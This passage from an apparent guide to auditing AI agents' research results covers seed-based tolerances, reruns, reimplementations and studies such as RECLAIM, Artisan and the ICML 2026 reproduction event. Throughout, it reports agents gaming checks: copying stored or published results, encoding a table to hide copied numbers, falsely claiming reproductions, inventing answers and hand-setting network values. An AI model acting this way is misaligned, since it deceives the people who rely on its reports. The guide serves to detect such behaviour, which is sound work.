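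Some tools automate parts of the procedure without using AI. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) describes Metacheck, which runs a paper's R or Python code and checks whether it produces the reported results. Metacheck also looks for common faults, including missing files, file paths that work only on the original computer, and reported values that no code computes. By default, it runs the code on the user's computer, where a malicious script could read or delete files. Its sandbox setting runs the code in a container on a copy of the files, without internet access, and stops it after ten minutes. An auditor would have to raise that limit for most training runs, including the 15-minute ones here.

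Before starting a long run, an auditor can have an agent look for likely obstacles. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' findings with problems that people had reported on GitHub for 1,149 machine learning papers. Without running any code, the best agent found at least one problem related to the reported ones for about 90% of the papers, although agents were less reliable at locating a problem's exact source.

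### Why honest reruns differ

Even sound code may give a slightly different score each time it runs. The seed usually determines the classifier's starting values and the order of the training examples, so a new seed produces a somewhat different classifier. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, which can change the total because computers round after each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. New library versions can change default settings or stop old code from running.

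Research that uses language models has the same problem. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that journals should accept small deviations in such work instead of demanding identical output. The deviations should mostly affect later decimal places of the final estimates. If tiny changes in the input produce very different results, the analysis is unstable, and a wider tolerance would hide that instability.

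An auditor should treat a rerun with the original seed differently from one with a new seed. Suppose three runs with the original seed, on the same type of GPU, give 827, 826 and 827 correct answers. A difference of one or two answers is normal for that seed, and a score of 809 needs an explanation, though it might be quite ordinary with a new seed.

### Deriving a tolerance from the spread across seeds

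Let s be the standard deviation of the score across seeds. The mean of n runs has a variance of s²/n, and the mean of m other runs has a variance of s²/m. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of s√(1/n + 1/m). The tolerance is then

tolerance = t × s × √(1/n + 1/m),

where n is the number of runs behind the reported figure and m is the number of new runs. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few runs. For a tolerance that 95% of sound results would meet, t is 2.26 if the estimate of s comes from ten runs.

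Suppose the auditor trains the winning variant with ten new seeds, and the runs get 812, 789, 806, 821, 795, 803, 818, 784, 809 and 793 items right. The mean is 803 items (80.3%), and the standard deviation, s, is 12.5 items (1.25 percentage points). The reported 82.7% is 2.4 points higher than the new mean. Whether that gap is too large depends on how the paper describes the 82.7%.

| The paper's description of its 82.7% | n | Tolerance | Result |
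|---|---|---|---|
| a single run | 1 | 3.0 points | within tolerance |
| mean of three seeds | 3 | 1.9 points | outside |
| mean of ten seeds | 10 | 1.3 points | outside |

The single run passes because a method that averages 80.3% will sometimes score 82.7%. That score is genuine but a poor guide to the method's performance, so the auditor should report the new mean alongside the verdict. The auditor should also rerun the baseline with ten seeds. If it averages 80.0% with a similar spread, the variant's gain is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is no evidence of an improvement.

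The auditor can't know s before the runs, but can fix the formula, the seeds and the number of runs. Using only the agent's own three scores of 827, 791 and 803 would not work well, because their standard deviation is 18 items and t rises to 4.30, making the tolerance for one new run about nine points. A method with very unstable scores also gets a wide tolerance, and the auditor should report that instability as a finding. A 95% tolerance rejects one sound number in 20 on average, so in a table of 20 independent sound numbers, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails.

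Some studies use a fixed percentage instead. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses of published papers, and counted an estimate as reproduced if it was within 10% of the published one or within half a unit of its last printed decimal. This may suit regression coefficients, but for the classifier it would accept anything from 74.4% to 91.0%, including the baseline's 80%. Missing a tolerance also doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. The estimates for 271 papers fell outside the study's tolerance, but an auditing agent found more than minor errors in the rebuilt analyses of only 24 of them.

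### Scripts that copy the answer

A rerun can print the right number without repeating the experiment. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, studied this problem with Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's code and data. Artisan receives the table with question marks in place of the digits. A program runs the finished script in a fresh container and compares its output with the real table. If some values are wrong, Artisan is told which ones were right but not what the others should be. A language model then judges whether the script computes the results or copies them.

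Baek and Pradel classified 30 scripts that agents had written to copy the results.

| Source of the copied numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| results files stored with the code | 12 |
| text extracted from the paper's PDF | 7 |
| outputs saved in notebooks | 7 |
| hidden values inferred from the paper's prose | 3 |
| a preprint downloaded from the internet | 1 |

During development, an agent that could see the unmasked table encoded it so that the numbers wouldn't appear as plain text in its script. Baek and Pradel conclude that blocking each trick separately is infeasible, so they rely on the judge instead. But 19 of the 30 scripts copied from stored results or notebook outputs, which an auditor can delete before the run. The other 11 used the paper, which the auditor can keep off the machine. It seems best to remove these sources and also use the judge, since an auditor may overlook a results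 file among hundreds of data files.

The judge passed 3 of the 30 copying scripts as genuine and wrongly flagged 2 of the 60 genuine ones. One of the wrongly flagged scripts printed a file it had just created, but the judge, which can't run code, mistook the file for a stored result. Deleting the file before the run would have shown that the script creates it. With the judge, the number of copying scripts Artisan submitted on the study's 60 tasks fell from 21 to 2, and the number of genuine reproductions rose from 27 to 44.

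Of those 44 scripts, 20 only processed stored raw outputs, without repeating the experiment that produced them. Baek and Pradel call this "last-mile" reproduction. In the classifier example, such a script would count the correct answers in the 1,000 saved labels. This confirms the arithmetic, but the agent could have invented the labels. The judge doesn't make this distinction reliably. It classified 11 of 30 last-mile scripts as full reproductions. An auditor should check whether any training took place.

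One way to check that a script computes its reported score is to change the input and see whether the output changes. If the auditor shuffles the training labels, a real classifier's accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing. If the script still prints the original 82.7%, it is getting that number from somewhere other than the training labels. It is also suspicious if ten different seeds all give exactly the same score.

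Repairs can also hide a discrepancy. One paper reported p-values adjusted for multiple tests, but its code saved them before adjusting them. After the comparison program rejected the unadjusted values, Artisan correctly worked out the reason and added the missing step to its script. An auditor who saw only the matching table would not know that the supplied code gives different numbers. An agent that gets feedback on every attempt may also keep changing the code until the table matches. The auditor should therefore record what the unchanged code does before allowing any repairs.

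Baek and Pradel also found 20 tables that were inconsistent with the published code, in 13 of the 23 papers, all of which had passed a conference's check of their code. For nine tables, the public code or data differed from the version behind the paper. Five tables had copying errors, four had rounding errors, and two had errors in the code or data. Five of the 20 were in an earlier paper that Pradel had co-written.

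### Rerunning thousands of papers

Agents are now good at getting other people's code to run. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic instructions, and must rerun the code and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard declares the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page, after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored well in the Claude Code harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers already stored in the files. After they corrected the benchmark, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and the next four solved 38 each.

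The harness makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks in one harness and 20 in another. In one failure, broken links left its data folder empty, so it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Agents that fixed the specific fault in the code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program. The agents' confidence didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, and it averaged 32% when 93% of the answers were right.

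Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Working alone took about twice as long, and 5 of the 25 solo sessions reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work. This experiment measured speed, not accuracy. CORE-Bench measures accuracy, but its original tasks came from papers whose code was known to run, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent would recognise a result that can't be reproduced.

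The largest project so far covers 4,452 economics articles from five leading journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations using the published code and data, and compared the results with the published findings. The workflow flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices for 3,460 articles (78%). That number may change because the checks are largely complete for the articles but less so for the appendices.

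An article counts toward the 78% if the workflow flags a discrepancy anywhere in it or its appendix, so the figure isn't the share of findings that are wrong. If a long article has 200 numbers and each has an independent 0.75% chance of a discrepancy, the chance of at least one is 78%, even though more than 99% of the numbers match. Some of the discrepancies may also be the workflow's own errors.

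Studies that count other things report much higher success rates. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* examined 110 articles from journals that require researchers to share data and code, and found that more than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI workflow on 384 political science studies. They compared only the main estimates in regression tables, so a wrong average in a descriptive table would not count against a study. Of the 251 studies with accessible code and data, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible. Anyone who reports a reproduction rate should therefore say whether it refers to articles, claims or single numbers, and which differences count as failures.

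Once the code runs, an auditor can also test how fragile the result is by removing small amounts of data. Schwartz and colleagues did this for 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, leaving out a single unit, such as one observation, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An ordinary rerun would have reproduced those estimates without showing that they were fragile.

### What a rerun catches and what it repeats

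| Problem in the example | What happens in a rerun | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the 82.7% | the code gives another score or none | yes |
| The agent cleaned the data by hand and left out the step | the code stops, or the score changes | yes |
| The 82.7% came from an older version of the code | the current version gives a different score | yes |
| The agent reported its luckiest seed | new seeds average 80.3% | yes, but only with new seeds |
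| Test messages are in the training data | the classifier trains on them again | no |
| "Accuracy" leaves out messages that the classifier is unsure about | the code leaves them out again | no |
| The agent hardly tuned the baseline | the baseline scores about 80% again | no |

The problems in the last three rows are in the code or data, so a rerun repeats them even on a clean machine. A rerun also checks only the results for which the agent supplied code, and many papers include other results too.

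Rerunning with new seeds corrects only part of the bias from picking the best of 40 variants. Random variation between seeds averages out over ten runs, but every run uses the same 1,000 messages. Even if the ten seeds had averaged 82%, the variant could still be no better than the baseline on new messages.

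## Reimplementing the method from its written description

In a reimplementation, a separate agent (the reproduction agent) writes a new program from the paper's description. A rerun repeats any trick in the original code, such as a scoring function that skips difficult messages, but the new program won't contain the trick unless the paper describes it.

### What new code can expose

Two programs written independently are unlikely to contain the same score-raising bug. If the paper omits a step that affects the score, the new program won't include that step, and the two programs' scores will differ.

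Sometimes the released code doesn't apply the method in the paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers. One paper proposed a change to the layers of a language model. The released program converted the name of the option for this change to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals, so it never applied the change. Another paper specified 0.9 for one setting, but the training script never passed the value on, so the program used 0.5 and gave no error. An agent spotted each fault while preparing to run the code. Rerunning the code unchanged would have repeated both faults, whereas a program written from the paper would have applied the change and used 0.9.

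Writing new code doesn't help if the problem is in the data or the description. As in a rerun, the new program will train on any test messages that are in the supplied training data, and it will be tested on the same 1,000 messages that were used to pick the winner. If the paper describes an unfair comparison, the new program will repeat it.

### The procedure

1. Write a brief from the paper that covers the method, data, metric and settings, with every result left blank. Someone other than the reproduction agent should do this.
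2. Decide what will count as agreement, including the number of seeds and the formula for the tolerance. Compare the gain over the baseline as well as the score.
3. Give the reproduction agent the brief, the raw data and an empty results table. Keep the paper and the original code off its machine, and block web access. If possible, use a different model from the research agent's, to avoid shared mistakes.
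4. Have the agent list every detail that the brief leaves open, with its choice and the reason.
5. Build the baseline first and check that it scores about 80%, as in the paper.
6. Train the variant and the baseline with ten seeds each.
7. Freeze the code and the list of guesses, and only then compare the results with the paper's 82.7%.
8. If they disagree, look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

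The run with the repaired language model code shows why the second step includes the gain. The paper reported a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 25.76 with the new method and 26.73 without it. The agent got 24.93 and 25.07. The benchmark counted this as a reproduction because the agent's perplexity with the new method was close enough to the paper's, but the gain had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. The agent used only one seed, so the smaller gain may be partly due to chance.

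### Hiding the reported numbers

An agent that knows the target score can adjust its guesses until its own score is close to it. Suppose the paper leaves five yes-or-no choices open, which gives 32 possible programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If their scores on the 1,000 messages varied independently, the best of the 32 scores would average about 82.6%. The agent could then report that it had confirmed the 82.7%.

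Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied a paper's results when they could see them. In the final version, one model extracts the paper's methods but none of its results, and another turns each results table into an empty template. The reproduction agent gets only the methods, the templates and the data. A program then scans the files and web addresses the agent opened, a model reviews each run for violations, and a separate check looks for results typed directly into the code.

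Other studies let the agent see reported results. Salunkhe and colleagues give the agent the target value but not the settings that produced it, and Huang gives agents the whole paper. Seeing the results helps an agent notice its own mistakes, but it makes a matching result weaker evidence. For the classifier, a reasonable compromise is to reveal the baseline's 80% and hide the variant's 82.7%.

### Checking parts and recording guesses

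A short test of one component can save hours of training. In one of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, an agent replaced a routine that wouldn't work on its hardware, and training then produced invalid numbers. A test using about eight seconds of GPU time showed that the two routines used "true" and "false" with opposite meanings. With the values swapped, their outputs differed by less than 0.001.

Another agent ignored a warning of this kind. Its version of a paper's baseline scored 54.21%, while the paper reported 61.4%. The agent built the new method on it anyway and reached 40.82%, against a target of 65.9%. That result doesn't show whether the paper's method works, because the agent never had a working baseline.

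*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a useful format for recording guesses about missing details. For each one, the agent records a question, the assumption it made, the test of that assumption and the evidence for its final choice. The agent must also write down how it will judge a result before judging it. Failed runs stay in the record, and a program compares hashes to catch figures copied from the paper.

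Hans and Bilionis had AI agents reimplement the methods of four papers from their written descriptions, three times each, and the agents matched all 158 of the results they had set out to reproduce. The setup made matches more likely, because the agents chose which results to reproduce and, where the paper gave no standard, the rule for accepting each one. They could also see the paper's numbers, and follow-up prompts told them to continue until everything matched. An auditor should limit the number of attempts in advance and accept "not reproduced" as a normal outcome.

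### How often agents succeed with machine learning papers

Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one target result in advance, usually from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and set a limit on GPU time. They sorted the papers by what the original researchers had released. Four agents each attempted every paper once, and a language model graded the attempts from the logs and outputs.

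| Agent | Code, data and trained model released (34 papers) | No trained model (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

All four agents did worst without code. Having to train the model made little difference overall, although the strongest agent's rate fell from 41% to 27%. But the groups contain different papers, and those without code needed about 19 GPU hours on average, compared with about four for those with everything released, so missing code is probably not the only reason for the low rates in the last column.

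The most common mistake was implementing all or part of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, including 38 of the 132 runs without released code. The two strongest agents accounted for only 20 of the 63. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average.

The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its rates probably understate what the best agents can do. People often fail to reproduce papers too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by the researcher Edward Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the original code, though these were different papers from those in the study.

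The standard for success was also fairly loose. When a target was a single value and the paper gave no tolerance, any result within 5% of the target counted as a match, so the baseline's 80% would again match 82.7%.

### Why other studies report very different rates

PaperBench (2025), an early benchmark of this kind, tested how well agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. Their attempts were graded using detailed rubrics written with the papers' authors. The original scores are for models that are now far out of date. The newer studies report success rates from 14% to more than 80%, a range largely explained by differences in what they count as success.

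| Study | Field | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | machine learning, no code released | the chosen result is within tolerance | 15% of papers (best agent) |
| Kohler and colleagues | social science | a coefficient is within the original's 95% confidence interval | over 80% of the coefficients produced (best agent) |
| Huang | computational physics | a number is within 5% of the published one | 75.8% of 571 claims |
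| *PAPERBENCHX* | 12 areas of science and engineering | more than 90% of the points on a rubric | 13.98% of tasks (best agent) |

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 papers that people had already found fully reproducible. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The agent produced only 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the sign right for about 74% of all the coefficients. Checking whether a result falls within the original confidence interval can also be a lenient test. If the original coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.25, any value from 0.01 to 0.99 counts as a match.

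The most common cause of differing results was an incomplete or incorrect description of the analysis in the paper. One dataset stored political parties as numbers, and the description left out which number meant Democrats. One agent guessed 100, but the correct number was 200. Another agent guessed correctly, so its table was closer to the original.

The same agent can also guess differently from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reimplement 20 papers, three times each. The overall grades of most tables barely changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs. One reimplementation is weak evidence about any single number, so it's worth running two or three.

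Huang's agents attempted 111 papers that used the same simulation software. Their median error was 0.9%. The agents chose which calculations to attempt within two to four hours, so the 75.8% leaves out work that was too long or too difficult. By a stricter standard, only 6 of the 111 papers earned the top grade of "exact".

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry. Experts chose the experiment for each task, and a program reran every submission from a clean start before grading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 tasks and earning 59% of the points on average. For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents produced a full reproduction. The agents were better at building and running the simulations than at producing evidence for the paper's claim.

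Requiring more than 90% of the points makes the rate of full success much lower than the average score. The typical task has 38 criteria. If an agent met each one 85% of the time, independently and with equal weights, it would average 85% but pass the 90% mark on only about 16% of tasks. In practice, successes were concentrated in a few tasks, and average scores varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. Computational materials science is close to Huang's field, which helps to reconcile the two studies.

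The length of the experiment also seems to matter. A regression usually runs in seconds or minutes, so an agent can correct a mistake and try again many times. Only one of the 48 attempts at the longest experiments in RECLAIM succeeded, even though the agents used just 6% of the GPU time allowed. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that long experiments are also more complicated, which would explain why extra time alone doesn't help.

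Stronger models would probably raise RECLAIM's rates, but perhaps not by much. In *PAPERBENCHX*, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer version of RECLAIM's strongest agent, reproduced seven.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

Reproduction agents can cheat too, and training may reduce this. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a larger coding agent. Each task was to recreate one figure that had been blacked out of a paper, within 60 minutes and using one-seventh of a GPU. Agents could scale the experiment down if the original was too large.

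In one task, the original figure showed whether a game-playing agent could apply skills learned during exploration to new problems. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made set of skills, including ones that solved the test problems, so it never tested whether the agent could learn them. Faraday ran the exploration phase and used the skills learned there. In another task, Faraday's coding agent tried to set a network's values by hand after training failed. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

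Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks used in its training and 60% of those held back. The scores are an AI judge's ratings of quality, so they don't measure how often Faraday reproduces a result. The judge's ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, Falck and colleagues had picked cases on which two versions of the judge disagreed, and the experts agreed with one another only slightly more (0.30).

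### Choosing between a rerun and a reimplementation

| | Rerun | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | working code and data | a full description and data |
| Cost in the example | five hours of GPU time | the same, plus writing a brief, new code and a search for the cause of any difference |
| Agreement suggests | the supplied files produce the reported number | the described method produces the number without hidden help from the original code |
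| Disagreement suggests | the files are incomplete, the number is wrong or the seed was lucky | any of these, or a bad guess or a bug in the new code |

A reimplementation that matches the original result is stronger evidence than a rerun that matches it, provided the reproduction agent didn't know the result beforehand. A mismatch is much harder to interpret. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target result. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they can't tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault. If an agent can rebuild only 15% of published methods, another failure is very weak evidence against the paper.

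A disagreement is stronger evidence against a paper's result if the same setup reproduces a related result. One paper in Huang's study reported that an energy level in tungsten disulfide splits by 571 millielectronvolts (meV), but the agent calculated 429 meV. The agent's calculation for molybdenum disulfide, a similar material, matched the paper within 2%, which made a general error in its method less likely. Experiments give 400 to 410 meV for tungsten disulfide, much closer to the agent's value than to the paper's.

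It makes sense to start with a rerun when code is available, because a rerun takes less work and is easier to interpret. If the rerun fails, the research agent should correct its files before anyone writes new code. If it succeeds and an important decision depends on the result, a reimplementation is worth the extra work. Without code, a reimplementation is the only way to repeat the experiment on the same data. If the description is too vague to follow, the auditor should report that as a finding.

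### When the rerun gives 82.7% and the reimplementation gives 80%

Suppose the auditor runs the original code with ten new seeds and gets an average of 82.7%, while the reimplementation averages 80.0%, the same as the baseline. If the scores of both programs have a standard deviation of 1.25 points across seeds, the tolerance for the difference is about 1.2 points, so the 2.7-point gap is too large to attribute to the seeds. With only one run of each program, the tolerance would have been about 4.0 points, and the auditor would have needed more runs before looking for a cause.

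| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different scoring | score both programs' labels with both scoring functions | the same labels get two different scores |
| Different data | compare the messages left after cleaning | the original program drops some messages |
| A bug in the new code | compare its baseline with the paper's | its baseline scores well below 80% |
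| A wrong guess | change the recorded guesses one at a time | one change closes the gap, and does so again with new seeds |
| A step that the paper omits | find it in the original code and add it to the new program | the score rises to about 82.7% |
| Different software | run both programs in the same environment | the gap disappears |

The scoring test should come first because it needs no training. Suppose the original classifier labels 800 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but its scoring function skips 60 messages that the classifier is unsure about. The classifier got only 23 of those 60 right, so the function reports 777 out of 940, or 82.7%. The new scoring function counts all 1,000 messages and gives 80%. The auditor should then rescore the original baseline with the new function, because the baseline's true score may be below 80% if the original function skipped messages there too.

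If both functions score the original labels at 82.7%, the difference in scores comes from the data or the training. The auditor can then train the new program on the messages the original program cleaned. A score of 82.7% would suggest that the cleaning caused the difference, while a score of 80% would point to the training code.

An auditor who finds an omitted step still has to check whether the paper's claim is right. Suppose the paper doesn't mention that the original code trains five copies of the classifier and averages their predictions. Adding this step to the reimplementation raises its score from 80.0% to 82.7%. The auditor should then add it to the baseline. If the baseline rises to 82.5%, nearly all of the gain came from the averaging, and the method the paper describes contributed about 0.2 points.

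## When the reproduction agent's verdict is wrong

An organisation with hundreds of results to check is more likely to read only the reproduction agent's final verdict than to work through the tests that usually show why two programs disagree. That verdict can be wrong in either direction. In a false confirmation, the agent reports that it reproduced a result when it didn't, or when the claim is wrong. In a false refutation, it reports that a result fails when the claim is correct.

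### What agents claimed and what they had done

In RECLAIM, the benchmark of 100 machine learning papers, each agent ended its run by stating whether it believed it had reproduced the target result. Salunkhe and colleagues then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit the run. The auditor treated the agent's claims as unproven and traced each number to the execution behind it. When the logs left doubt, it wrote its own scripts to recompute the score from the saved outputs. If the agent had copied a number from the paper or typed it into the code, the run's grade was reduced to zero.

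| Agent | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| The other two agents together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

The gap of 55 between claimed and actual successes understates the number of errors, because false claims and unclaimed successes partly cancel out. MiniMax made at least 33 false claims and two other agents made at least 30 between them, so about half of the 128 claims were wrong. DeepSeek had at least eight successes that it didn't claim, although some of these may be runs without a readable verdict, of which there were 41 among the four agents' 400 runs.

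The auditor also makes mistakes. Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's list of reproductions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is twice the number of runs on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. The auditor counted 73 reproductions. If the graders had counted the same number, the lists would share about 60, and each would include about 13 that the other lacked. Errors of this size can't explain why MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 10. RECLAIM didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which may judge their own work better.

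### How an agent confirms a result it hasn't reproduced

The easiest way for an agent to appear to reproduce a result is to find the published number and return it. Some agents write scripts that copy stored results, and nine runs in RECLAIM ended with a number that was already in the released files.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, measured how agents' answers change when they can also read the paper they are reproducing. Claude Code and Codex were given the code and data for 54 studies and asked 221 questions about the results. Ten of the questions could not be answered because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to say so. Each agent tried every question three times, so each made 30 attempts at the unanswerable ones.

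| What the agent received | Claude Code: wrong answers of 30 | Codex: wrong answers of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 0 | 0 |
| Code, data and the paper | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with a prompt that favours agreement | 9 | 12 |

The prompt told agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the paper's. Alizadeh and colleagues report that this prompt made both agents worse on the impossible tasks. But the runs with the prompt also included the paper, so they should be compared with the second row, and in that comparison only Codex got worse. The prompt also made Codex more persistent. Codex failed to answer 0.5% of all tasks, down from 17.8% with code and data alone, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. Anyone who chose a prompt by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the one that led Codex to invent the most answers.

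Knowing which paper a result comes from may affect the outcome. On 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both answered every question correctly when they could see the titles and the researchers' names. Without these, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. Codex also failed to complete 16.7% of the tasks, so it's unclear whether the titles and names had helped it recall answers or get the code running.

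An agent can also run an easier experiment than the one in the paper. In RECLAIM, 46 runs carried out the wrong experiment. A more extreme substitution appeared in a public event to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. One entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested whether a model solved more of ten problems when it had extra attempts, and presented this as a "faithful" stand-in for papers' claims about accuracy and reasoning. It did label the test as toy-scale, as the event's rules required. Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allows toy experiments only if the real experiment is unavailable or infeasible, and the agent has to name the obstacle. An agent may replace a paid model with a similar open one if the model isn't the paper's own contribution and the agent records the swap.

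An agent that sets the tolerance after seeing its score can make almost any result fit. For example, if it scores 80.0%, it could then choose a 5% tolerance and declare a paper's reported 82.7% reproduced.

Trying specifications until one agrees with the paper is harder to notice, because each can be defensible. Alizadeh and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the supplied code produces an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, but the paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03. The agent changes the control variables, drops part of the sample or computes the standard errors differently until it gets 0.18. If each specification has an independent 10% chance of landing within the tolerance by luck, the chance that at least one of k specifications does so is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% for 10 specifications and 88% for 20. An auditor should therefore count a match only for the specification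 the agent named in advance.

The experiment doesn't measure how often agents search in this way. In the solvable tasks, the supplied code already gave the published results, so the agents had no disagreement to remove. In the impossible tasks, they filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

### How an agent rejects a sound result

Most of the failed attempts in RECLAIM are not evidence against the papers. A language model sorted 372 of the 400 runs by their main outcome.

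| Main outcome | Runs | A valid test of the paper's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 | yes |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 | yes, apart from differences in seed and hardware |
| Built the method without checking any part of it | 63 | no |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | no |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 | no |
| Never produced a number | 68 | no |
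| Returned a number that came with the files | 9 | no |

Outside the first row, only 76 of 300 runs carried out the intended experiment faithfully. If an organisation had treated every failure as a refutation, about three in four of those refutations would have lacked a valid test.

Many runs produced no number because their setup failed. MiniMax could not install the software for eight of the papers with complete releases, in five cases because a package had no version for the cluster's type of processor. DeepSeek also ran into missing packages. It solved the problem for one paper by rebuilding the package from source. For another, it got a number using a replacement it had written but never checked, so the auditor disqualified the run.

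Using the wrong released file is a subtler error, because the program runs normally and prints a plausible score. For seven papers, the released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper, so an agent that relies on the file measures something the paper never reported. The two stronger agents made most of the common errors in RECLAIM less often than the other agents did, but they made this one at least as often.

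Scaled-down tests often lack the precision to detect a real improvement. Suppose the variant really is 2.7 points better than the baseline, and exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of messages. With only 100 test messages, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, and the test will show no gain, or a loss, roughly one time in four. Training on less data can also hide an improvement, because some methods help only at full size.

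Agents also give up early. In RECLAIM, failed attempts left most of their computing allowance unused. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a similar pattern in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour. There, 97.4% of runs ended before using half of their token budget. An agent may also misread the claim, for instance by testing a classifier meant for one inbox on another organisation's messages.

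### When agents disagree about the same paper

The ICML event ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, and 1,221 people took part with their coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims, often with several verdicts for the same paper. An automated judge, instructed to distrust the agents' own assessments, found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced results in 266. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

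In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, a commenter counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims, and for 142 of them another participant's logbook had a "verified" verdict on exactly the same text.

One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a parameter α over a range that includes the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint with 60 network widths, found that a curvature had the wrong sign and reported the claim as false. Another participant's agent tested four smaller values with three widths. It also found a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence, and it reported the claim as true. The judge accepted both verdicts because it graded each logbook on its own evidence. A genuine counterexample at the endpoint is enough to refute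 the claim. Four successes inside the range can't confirm it for the whole range, so the second agent should have reported that the claim held for the four values it tested.

The scoring also gave participants a reason to avoid uncertain verdicts. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy test earned one, and an inconclusive result earned none. Only 26 of the 3,883 claims judged in the top two participants' logbooks were marked inconclusive.

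People then reviewed the most serious findings. Abid lists several confirmed problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. Some counterexamples appeared only late in an experiment, so short runs had missed them. Reviewers also found that some of the claimed falsifications were wrong.

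Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. This protects researchers from false accusations. But for verified claims, Hugging Face promised a staff review only of the winners' logbooks (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). A false confirmation, such as one from a short run that missed a late counterexample, would therefore probably have kept its "verified" verdict.

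### Testing the checker on known cases

An organisation can measure how often a reproduction agent errs by giving it results whose status is already known:

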